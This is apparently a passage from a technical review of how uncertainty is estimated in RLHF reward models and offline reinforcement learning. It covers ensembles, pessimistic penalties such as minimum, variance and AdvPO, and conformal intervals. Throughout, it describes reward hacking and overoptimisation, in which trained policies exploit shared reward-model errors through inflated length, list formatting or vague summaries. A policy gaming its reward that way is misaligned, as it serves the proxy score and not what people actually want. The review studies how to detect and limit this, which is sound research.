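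The second rule may have gone wrong because disagreement does not measure ignorance, because the rule uses a good measure badly, or because all the comparisons are about equally informative. To tell these explanations apart, Gleave and Irving needed data with known true probabilities. They trained a reward model, called the oracle, on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew new labels at random from the oracle's probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the newly labelled data. They measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

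If disagreement measures ignorance, the comparisons with the most disagreement should tend to have the largest errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for about 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). If the two quantities are jointly normal, then for two comparisons picked at random, the one with more disagreement would also have the larger error about 62% of the time. Larger networks helped modestly, while resampling the data made no significant difference.

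So the disagreement contained some information about error, but too little to help much in choosing labels. Gleave and Irving tested only one task, and they note that random choice may be a strong competitor on that task. The experiment also can't detect mistakes about human judgement that the oracle shares with the ensemble, because those count as correct.

### What good calibration establishes

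An ensemble can be well calibrated and still be poor at identifying its own errors, because calibration is a property of averages over many predictions. Suppose people prefer the first response with probability 0.9 in half of all comparisons and 0.1 in the other half, and a reward model that cannot distinguish the two groups predicts 0.5 every time. The first response wins half of all comparisons, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions give a developer no help in choosing between two responses.

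*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) defines the missing knowledge precisely. For a fully calibrated model, the average logarithmic loss equals the average entropy of its predictions. Part of this entropy is aleatoric, and the rest is information about the outcome that the input contains but the model doesn't capture. In the example, where the probabilities are again 0.9 and 0.1, the model is missing 0.53 bits per comparison. The paper divides this epistemic part into a component that an ensemble can access and one that it can't. If every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5 in the example, the members never disagree, and the ensemble can't access any of the missing information.

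Good calibration shows that the averaged probabilities match observed frequencies on data like the test data. It doesn't show how much of the uncertainty more labels would remove, which predictions are wrong, or whether this match will hold when a policy writes unusual responses.

### Why a shared network makes members agree

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. This is easiest to see with linear heads on a frozen network. The network turns a response into an embedding z, and head i scores it as θᵢ · z, the sum of the numbers in z after each is multiplied by that head's own weight for it. If two responses have the same embedding, each head scores them equally, whatever its weights.

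Suppose the shared embedding of a short biography barely changes when its dates are wrong. Every head will then score the correct and incorrect versions almost equally, even if no training comparison ever involved a date. The heads agree because they share an input, not because the training data supports their judgment. Training more heads won't help, because they would all receive the same embedding.

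Fine-tuning the whole network loosens this constraint because the members can change what the embedding represents, but they still start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them. Gleave and Irving conjecture that staying close to the pretrained network lets a reward model learn from relatively few comparisons but also keeps the members alike. Some of their agreement is justified, since the pretraining text contains information about what a good answer looks like. But when five members make the same prediction because of their shared pretraining, their agreement is no stronger evidence for it than one member's prediction.

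Banerjee and Gopalan found a lot of disagreement among heads on a frozen network, which is consistent with this account's claim that disagreement can be too small. Linear heads can weight the features in the embedding very differently, especially after a short training run from random starting values, but they cannot differ about anything the embedding leaves out.

### Varying the pretraining run

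If the shared network is the problem, disagreement among reward models from separate pretraining runs should be more informative. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each version had a different random seed, which determined its initial weights and which part of the text collection it saw. They fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing news summaries consistent with the article.

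The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data. The largest ones predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation across models of only 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for best-of-n selection, in which a policy generates n responses to a prompt and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. When two of the largest reward models each selected from the same 16 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they didn't.

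The summaries that each reward model scored highest also received lower scores from the other models. When the largest models each selected the highest-scoring of 64 summaries, they gave their selections an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave these summaries an average of 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. Selecting the highest score favours summaries that the selecting model overrates, and rescoring with a model from the same pretraining run revealed a drop of 0.25 points, less than half the 0.53 points revealed by a model from a different run. At the two smaller model sizes, the same-run drop was less than a third of the different-run drop.

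As reinforcement learning trained the policy on one reward model's scores, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated, particularly under a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different pretraining runs. This is consistent with the assumption behind ensembles, which predicts that disagreement will rise as the policy moves away from responses like those in the reward models' training data.

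Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models, which came either from five pretraining runs or from one pretraining run with five fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often a larger reward model, T5-XXL, preferred the selected response to one from the original policy. The ensembles in the table average their members' scores.

| Reward model (3 billion parameters) | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
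|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs performed better on both tasks. However, averaging alone can produce such gains by cancelling individual models' errors, so the gains aren't evidence that disagreement shows where the models are wrong.

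The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The next table shows T5-XXL's scores for dialogue policies trained on the 220-million-parameter reward models. The KL penalty gets weaker from left to right.

| Reward model (220 million parameters) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
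| Ensemble with different pretraining runs | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three rows end in overoptimisation. It set in later and did less damage with the ensemble from different pretraining runs, where quality peaked at β = 0.05 and had fallen by about a third at 0.025. With larger reward models, T5-XXL's scores showed no such decline for ensembles of this kind. But T5-XXL had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was used to evaluate. Eisenstein and colleagues also collected ratings from PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. These ratings also favoured the ensembles' results, but showed more overoptimisation. On the news summaries, ensembles of either kind helped only slightly.

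### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which the trained policies had drifted from both the original policy and the human-approved examples, and the ensemble prevented none of them. Policies trained for helpfulness began to write lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparison data had the list format that the researchers searched for, but the share rose to roughly half in policies trained on the ensemble or on three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers, since a summary that makes few claims is unlikely to contradict the article.

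The members came from separate pretraining runs, so a shared network can't explain the failures. But they learned from the same comparisons, in which people slightly preferred longer summaries. Suppose five members each pick up this tendency and add between 0.010 and 0.012 points per extra word. For a summary 200 words longer than any in the data, they add between 2.0 and 2.4 points. They disagree by at most 0.4 points, but their shared error could exceed 2 points if readers dislike such a long summary. Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failures similarly, saying that a policy can move to a region where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same direction, far from the responses on which they would disagree. They expect dropout to have the same weakness, because it also ignores an input's distance from the training data.

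### Comparing the newer methods

Pretraining several networks is too expensive for most developers, and more recent work has concentrated on getting better estimates from one. *RewardUQ* compares four such methods:

- 20 small heads on a frozen network
- 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head
- 20 dropout samples from a policy trained directly on comparisons, whose probabilities imply a reward for each response
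- a single linear head with an approximate posterior over its weights

The researchers trained the reward models on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. They started from either Qwen 3, a family of general language models with up to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork models, which are versions of Qwen 3 that another team had already fine-tuned on 26 million preference pairs.

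Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the researchers turn these into an interval from r − ku to r + ku, where k is a fixed multiplier. If the intervals of two responses don't overlap, the prediction of which is better counts as confident. A good method should be confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. Let a be the accuracy, C the share of all comparisons on which the method is confident and right, and W the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

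C / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

A model with 80% accuracy that is confident about everything has C = 0.8 and W = 0.2, and scores 0.40. If wider intervals reduce C to 0.6 and W to 0.05, the score rises to 0.58, because the model loses a quarter of its confident correct predictions but three quarters of its confident mistakes.

The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three datasets. The network's size and starting point affected the scores more than the choice of method did. The gains diminished as networks grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. Both methods that keep the network frozen did much better when they started from Skywork. When they started from the general Qwen 3 models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network itself. This fits the point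 above that a linear head can only use what the embedding contains. Most earlier studies started from general models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that they could have got better results from a network already tuned for scoring responses.

A better starting point improves the score, but it does not necessarily make disagreement a better measure of what the model does not know. All the heads share one network, so disagreement between them cannot reveal the uncertainty that the 26 million pairs left in it. The ranking score also depends on more than disagreement. If every response had an interval of the same width, a prediction would still count as confident whenever the gap between the two rewards was large enough, so an ordinary reward model with a fixed margin could score well.

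The calibration results also need careful interpretation. For the models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters that the researchers examined most closely, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the average error of the bounds was below 0.01. But a bound counts as wrong only if the observed frequency falls outside it, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every prediction would have no error. The researchers also discarded settings that were poorly calibrated on validation data before making the comparison. At 32 billion parameters, the bounds from the ensemble of heads on a general Qwen 3 model became much less reliable.

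*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training so that it can assess the quality of uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Its test pairs are therefore fixed responses that were not selected for high scores. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found appeared only after thousands of training steps had pushed a policy toward them.

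## Does penalising uncertain rewards stop a policy from exploiting them?

Penalising uncertain rewards reduces overoptimisation, and in some simulations it removes almost all of it. But a penalty on disagreement between reward models can't catch errors that all the models share. Penalties also differ in the kind of uncertainty they respond to, and some lower an answer's score just because people disagree about it.

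### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

Suppose five reward models score two responses to a prompt. All five give response A a score of 2. Four give response B a score of 4, and the fifth gives it −2. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining such scores into a single reward.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
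|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.8 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | −2 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2 | −0.08 | A |

Averaging the models' rewards does not penalise uncertainty. If one model greatly overrates a response, the mean rises too, and the policy can exploit the error. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. The minimum also has no weight to tune, but a single faulty low score is enough to block a good response.

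The variance rule uses all five scores. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by five, which gives response B a variance of 5.76. Dividing by four, the usual correction for a small sample, would give 7.2 and lower B's reward to −0.80. The rule also penalises an unusually high score as much as an unusually low one. A response with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 8 has the same variance as B, so its reward is 3.2 − 2.88 = 0.32. This is well below response A's reward, even though no model scores the response lower than A.

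### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who wants a response to look bad and can shift weight towards the models that score it lowest. Shifting weight has a price, which grows with the distance from the original weights. The response's effective reward is the lowest value that the adversary can achieve for

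E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q, p)

Here r is a model's score, p gives every model the same weight, Q is the adversary's choice of weights, E_Q is the average under those weights, and b sets the price. To find the minimum, define a particular set of weights

Q*(r) = p(r) e^(−r/b) / Z, where Z = E[e^(−r/b)]

and E is the average under equal weights. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = b (log p − log Q* − log Z). Substituting this for r turns the adversary's total into

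b × KL(Q, Q*) − b log Z

The KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when Q equals Q*. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, which leaves

effective reward = −b log E[e^(−r/b)]

For response B at b = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the one model that scores the response lower than the others do from 20% to 99%. The weighted average score falls to −1.94, the adversary's penalty for shifting the weights is 1.54, and the effective reward is their sum, about −0.40.

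When b is very large, the adversary can't afford to move any weight, and the formula gives the mean. As b approaches 0, moving weight becomes free, and the formula gives the minimum. The variance rule comes from expanding the formula as a series:

effective reward = mean − variance / (2b) + (third central moment) / (6b²) − …

Keeping only the first two terms gives the variance rule with a weight of 1/(2b). For normally distributed rewards the later terms are all 0, so the rule is exact. Response B's scores are far from normal, and the approximation gets much worse as b falls.

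| b | Effective reward of B | Variance rule with weight 1/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −26.0 |

When b is below 0.6, the variance rule gives B a reward below −2, the lowest score from any of the five models. The full formula never does this. It also treats high outliers more sensibly. At b = 1, it gives the response with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 8 a reward of 2.22, slightly above response A's.

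Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. Five scores give little information about the shape of a distribution, and even the variance estimated from them has a relative error of about 71%. With so few scores, the full formula gives a value that is too high on average, and when b is small, that value depends almost entirely on the lowest score.

The derivation doesn't determine how pessimistic to be. Response B beats response A only if b is above about 4.5. Hahami and colleagues set b equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, for simplicity, but acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles. With β at 0.01, a value that worked well for Coste and colleagues, this choice would give the variance a weight of 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues did not train a policy to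 test their setting.

### Why the Bayesian version rewards uncertainty

The same paper contains a second derivation, which reverses the sign. Suppose that a response with reward r succeeds with probability e^(r/b), after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. If the reward is uncertain, the probability of success is the average, E[e^(r/b)]. Now take the reference policy as a prior over responses and use Bayes' rule to update it on success. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by E[e^(r/b)]. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the old probability by e^(reward/b), so the two match if

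effective reward = b log E[e^(r/b)]

This is higher than the mean whenever the scores differ. For response B at b = 1 it is 3.78. The exponential curve gets steeper as it rises, so a chance of a higher reward adds more to the average than an equal chance of a lower one takes away.

This optimism comes from assuming that success grows exponentially with reward. Bayes' rule alone doesn't imply it, since someone who simply wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean. The pessimism likewise comes from assuming an adversary, which Hahami and colleagues do because they want to prevent overoptimisation. They regard the optimistic formula as right only if robustness is no concern.

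Whether to penalise uncertainty depends largely on whether people will label the responses that the policy tries. If they do, the label for an overrated response corrects the reward model after one bad attempt. Trying uncertain responses is then a good way to learn, and *RewardUQ* lists several methods that add an uncertainty bonus for this reason. If the reward model stays fixed, nothing corrects the error, and training keeps making the overrated response more likely.

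Policy training also searches for high scores, which tend to be overestimates. An ensemble's mean can therefore be too high for the responses the policy learns to produce, which is a reason to subtract a penalty from it. The mean of an accurate posterior would need no such correction, because it is already the best estimate for every response, however the policy finds it. But ensemble members are usually separate best fits to the same comparisons, not draws from an accurate posterior.

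### Tests with a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a simulation where a reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, replaced human judges. It chose between pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on these choices and combined them in ensembles of five, whose members differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the choices, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

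They first used the ensembles for best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold-model scores over those of a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Much of this gain came from having several models, since averaging their rewards without a penalty also raised the scores. Pessimism helped most clearly with noisy labels, where selecting by the mean led to overoptimisation but selecting by the minimum or the variance rule did not.

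Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that quality fell.

When the policy optimised the mean reward from five models trained on noisy labels, the variance among the models on its responses grew about 2.5 times. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%, so the policy was avoiding responses that the models disagreed about. The results did not depend much on the penalty's weight, and four models did about as well as five.

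These are strong results, but the gold model made them easier to get. It gives each response a single score, so every reversed label is an error by construction. The tests also can't reveal flaws that the gold model shares with the reward models trained on its labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles on real human comparisons and found that policies still exploited errors common to all members.

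### Penalties from a single reward model

Five large reward models take up a lot of memory during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one. They take the embedding z that the reward model computes just before its final score, and measure uncertainty as a multiple of

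√(zᵀ M⁻¹ z)

The matrix M is the sum of z zᵀ over all training responses, plus a small constant on its diagonal. The measure is large when an embedding points in a direction that few training responses share. For example, if 100 training embeddings point in one direction and 4 in another, all with length 1, the measure is about 0.1 for a new embedding in the first direction and 0.5 for one in the second. Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that the measure bounds most of the reward model's error, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

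They also argue that penalising every response separately is too pessimistic. Suppose the reward model doesn't know whether people prefer formal or informal replies. The true effect of formality on the reward could be anything from −1 to +1, and informality has the opposite effect. Separate penalties take 1 point from both formal and informal replies, although only one of the two styles can actually lower the reward. Their method, AdvPO, instead looks for the single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. A policy that writes half its replies in each style loses nothing, because any effect that lowers the reward for one half raises it equally for the other.

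In tests on human preference data, GPT-4, with help from people, compared AdvPO's responses with those of standard reinforcement learning. On Reddit summaries AdvPO won 75% of the comparisons and lost 18%, and on dialogue it won 31% and lost 20%. But AdvPO also had access to good reference responses. When standard training used the same references, AdvPO won 55% of the summary comparisons and lost 39%, so the references account for part of the improvement.

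Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a different sign of unfamiliarity for best-of-n selection. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses. They subtract a multiple of the squared error from the reward. Reinforcement-learning researchers had used the same kind of error as a bonus to make agents explore.

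Yu and colleagues selected from up to 512 responses by a small Llama model and measured how many of the selected responses were correct. The table shows the results for 512 responses, where overoptimisation was most severe.

| Selection by | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
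| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, including two with problems unlike the school maths the small network had learned from. But on the harder tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. Yu and colleagues explain that responses that only looked good misled the reward model. Its average accuracy on BigBench-Hard peaked at 17.3%, then fell to 1.7% as it had more responses to choose from.

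The penalty seems to work partly by favouring ordinary-looking answers. On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and subtracting the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th to first. Typical answers are often right in school maths, but such a penalty could do harm on tasks where the best response is unusual.

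### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, but it can also overoptimise. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the minimum rule to the probabilities from several policies. They split the comparisons into separate parts, train one policy on each, and give every response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the policies assigns to it, after an adjustment for each prompt.

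Leaving that adjustment aside, suppose two policies give three possible responses the following probabilities.

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Minimum | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17% |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 33% |

Response Y is not the most likely response under either policy, but it ranks first because neither gives it a low probability. The minimums add up to 0.6 here, and the sum shrinks as the policies disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I don't know" when the sum is very small.

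The method can provably compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well. Standard direct preference optimisation has no such guarantee unless the data cover every response that any policy might produce. The proof applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses, and it requires many policies. With 100 prompts, 10 responses to each and 95% confidence, the formula gives 43. The experiments with language models used two or three, because more policies meant less data for each, and this lowered quality in two of the models.

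The experiments nevertheless matched the theory's prediction. An automated judge compared the trained models' responses with the original model's. Under standard training, the trained model's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while under the new method it rose and stayed high. The new method's win rate peaked at 76.1% for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. For speed, these runs applied the minimum word by word instead of to whole responses, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

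### Conformal reward models

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into intervals that contain the true value with a chosen frequency. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict the quantiles of the ratings that a response might receive. It then uses rated responses held out of training to adjust the intervals until they contain about 90% of the ratings, and treats a score with a wide interval as unreliable.

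They designed the method for a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how far each score lies above or below the group's average. One absurdly high score can distort the whole group. In their example, a helpful response scores 8 and a long-winded one scores 20, which pulls the average of four responses up to 9. Training then discourages the helpful response. Pan and colleagues multiply each response's influence by

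signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the response's interval, and the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise. If the signal variance is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

This reduces the reward for the long-winded response, but the helpful one is still below the average of 9 because that average includes the score of 20. The method also isn't strictly pessimistic, since it weakens the pressure against uncertain bad responses as much as the pressure towards uncertain good ones.

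Pan and colleagues list reduced reward hacking among their results, but their experiments measure only how well the model predicts ratings on fixed data. For the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, the model explained 54% to 98% of the variation in ratings, depending on the dataset, one to three percentage points more than the best alternative. The guarantee of 90% coverage holds for responses like those used to adjust the intervals, but the researchers acknowledge that it may fail once training has changed what the policy writes.

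### What raises each penalty

Response B's scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −2 could also come from five people. In that case, the variance describes a difference of opinion, which more data won't remove. The formula of Hahami and colleagues gives −0.40 either way. They say the variance should track epistemic uncertainty, but the formula doesn't ensure this. Whether it does depends on how developers obtain the scores.

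In Banerjee and colleagues' method, each response's KL penalty grows with the variance of its reward, so the policy stays close to the reference model where rewards are uncertain. In a simulation with three possible responses and known variances, this cut the risk of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. For one language model, they estimated the variance with an ensemble. To estimate it for others, they prompted a large model to answer on behalf of a diverse population and give a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value, making the range wider if people would disagree strongly.

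Suppose this model gives one text a range of 40 to 60 and a more divisive text a range of 10 to 90. Both have a midpoint of 50, but with β = 1 the optimal policy makes the first text about four times as likely as the second, relative to the reference model. Adding the same number of points to every score changes nothing in standard training, but here it favours responses with less variance.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines both kinds of uncertainty in one penalty. It divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a weighted sum of the spread across the ensemble and the spread across annotators. This assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong when annotators disagree about it. Division also raises negative values (halving −4 gives −2), so uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

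In a grid world with traps that gave a misleading reward, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%. The agent's average reward was 1.23, compared with 10 for reaching the goal, so it may have avoided the traps without achieving much else. The experiment used simulated annotators, and the method has not been tried on a language model.

The penalties respond to a lasting division of opinion as follows.

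| Penalty | What raises it | Effect of a lasting division of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance or minimum (Coste and colleagues) | Reward models disagree | Some, but it should fade with more data |
| Minimum over policies (Barla and colleagues) | Policies trained on separate data disagree | Some, but it should fade with more data |
| Embedding distance (Zhang, Ton and colleagues) | Few similar training responses | None directly |
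| Feature prediction error (Yu and colleagues) | Response unlike the policy's usual ones | None directly |
| Interval width (Pan and colleagues) | Ratings of similar responses vary | Lasting penalty |
| Prompted score range (Banerjee and colleagues) | A model expects people to disagree | Lasting penalty |

Ensemble variance is harder to classify than the others. When Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, the variance was much higher from the start of policy training, so randomness in the labels raised a measure that is supposed to track epistemic uncertainty. Some of the increase is justified, because noisy labels provide less information and so leave more epistemic uncertainty. If two responses are equally likely to be the better one, a clean label provides 1 bit of information, but a label with a 25% chance of being reversed provides only 0.19 bits. The experiment doesn't show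 how much of the increase this explains.

The two measures of unfamiliarity avoid the problem by ignoring the labels, but they can therefore understate the reward model's uncertainty when the labels are poor. A hundred careless labels reduce the embedding measure as much as a hundred careful ones, although the reward model learns less from the careless ones.

### When people legitimately differ

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem. A frank reply is worth 5 points to 60% of users and 1 point to the other 40%, while a bland reply is worth 3 points to everyone. The frank reply has the higher average, 3.4, and most users prefer it. But its variance is 3.84, so the variance rule with a weight of 0.5 lowers its reward to 1.48.

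Training then amplifies the difference. Relative to the reference model, with β at 0.1, training on the averages would make the frank reply about 55 times as likely as the bland one. Training on the penalised rewards would instead make the bland reply about 4 million times as likely as the frank one. Across many prompts, such a policy would learn to avoid any answer that divides people, even when most of them want it.

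None of these experiments measured this harm, and most could not have detected it. The gold model represents a single set of preferences, and each maths problem has one correct answer, so in both cases a penalty on disagreement can only suppress errors or slow down learning. Detecting the harm would require ratings from users with different preferences, reported separately for each group.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by penalising only the epistemic part of the variance. Each member of an ensemble would predict both a mean and a variance for the ratings, and the penalty would use only the variance of the members' means. If five members had all learned how users rate the frank reply, each would predict a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 3.84. The means would be equal, so the penalty would be 0 and the frank reply would keep its reward of 3.4. Lou and colleagues built an ensemble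 of this type, but the variance within a single member also rose on unfamiliar problems. The separation also depends on having enough data. When users disagree and there are few ratings, the members' means will still differ by chance, and the frank reply will lose points until more people have rated replies like it.

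## How does conservative reinforcement learning treat chance and ignorance?

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions with random rewards, each with a standard deviation of 5. Action A has averaged 5 over 1,000 trials, and action B has averaged 6 over four. The standard error of the average is 5/√1,000 = 0.16 for A and 5/√4 = 2.5 for B. An agent that scores each action two standard errors below its average gives A about 4.7 and B 1.0, so it chooses A.

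A different agent might subtract half the standard deviation of the rewards themselves. This takes 2.5 points from both actions, so B still scores higher. The table adds action C, which has given a reward of exactly 4 in each of 1,000 trials.

| Action | Trials | Average reward | Standard deviation | Average minus two standard errors | Average minus half the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
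| A | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| C | 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Subtracting standard errors guards against ignorance, and the deduction shrinks as trials accumulate. An agent that instead subtracts part of the standard deviation is averse to risk, and would still prefer C to A after a million trials. Risk aversion makes sense when one bad outcome could be ruinous, but it doesn't correct for how little evidence the agent has about B. Chance and ignorance are not fully independent, because noise slows learning. For example, if B's rewards had a standard deviation of 10, its lower bound after four trials would be −4.

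### Why a fixed dataset favours overrated actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, such as medical records or logs of human driving. If it overrates an action, it can't find out by trying it, so the error remains, as it would in a reward model that is never updated.

Choosing the highest estimate makes this worse. Suppose the dataset also contains four trials of each of 100 actions that are worth 0 on average. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 will typically be about 6.3. In about nine datasets out of ten, at least one of these worthless actions will look better than A. If the agent uses the lower bound instead, this happens in about one dataset in 200. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls the problem spurious correlation, because the agent's choice and the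 error in its estimate come from the same data.

The errors can also spread when a task has many steps. Many algorithms learn Q-values, where a Q-value is the total reward an agent can expect after taking an action in a given state (the situation it is in). They train each Q-value towards

reward now + γ × highest Q-value in the next state

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the next action may be one that the data never contained, so its Q-value can be far too high. Training then copies this overestimate into the value of the action before it.

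### What pessimism guarantees

Jin and colleagues' solution is to subtract a margin from each estimate. Suppose that, with high probability, every estimate is within its margin of the true value. The agent picks the action b with the highest estimate minus margin. If the best action is really a*, then

true value of b ≥ estimate of b − margin of b ≥ estimate of a* − margin of a* ≥ true value of a* − 2 × margin of a*

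The outer steps hold because the margins are valid, and the middle step holds because the agent chose b. The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best action. With margins of two standard errors, it loses at most 0.63 if A is best, even if it has little data on the other actions, and at most 10 if B is best. With many actions, the margins must be wider for all of them to hold at once.

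For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The data need to cover only this path well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states the result more generally. Without pessimism, the standard guarantees need data that cover every policy under consideration, whereas a pessimistic agent can do nearly as well as any single policy that the data cover well.

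When the environment is linear in known features, the margin is a multiple of the same measure of unfamiliarity that Zhang, Ton and colleagues apply to a reward model's embeddings. If the recorded episodes cover the best policy's path, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes. No method can do much better in the worst case.

The guarantee holds only if the margins are valid, and for large neural networks nobody knows how to compute margins that are both valid and narrow enough to be useful. Practical methods use other quantities instead, and not all of them measure ignorance.

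### Planning with both kinds of uncertainty

PETS, a method by Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, estimates both kinds but penalises neither. It learns online, by acting, and later offline methods use similar ensembles. At each step it does the following:

1. Five networks, each trained on its own resample of the experience so far, predict a mean and a variance for the next state.
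2. For a candidate sequence of actions, PETS simulates 20 possible futures. In one version, each future uses the same network throughout and draws its next states at random from that network's predictions.
3. PETS averages the total reward over the 20 futures, searches for the sequence with the highest average, takes only its first action, and plans again.

The variation among futures predicted by the same network measures chance, and the variation between the networks' average predictions measures ignorance. But because PETS maximises the average reward, it doesn't penalise plans for either kind of uncertainty.

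Modelling uncertainty still helped. On a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as a leading method that learns without a model of the environment. When Chua and colleagues removed parts of the method, ensembles whose members predict variances did best on all but the simplest of four tasks, followed by a single network that predicts a variance, an ensemble without variances, and a single network without one. But the benefit of estimating ignorance depends on the task. *Bayesian Linear Regression on Deep Representations* (2019) found that PETS did poorly with a single network on a pole-balancing task, but that the choice of uncertainty estimate made little difference on a robot-arm control task.

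Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data. A low variance on such inputs is therefore no evidence that the prediction is reliable, which matters for offline methods.

### MOPO penalises predicted noise

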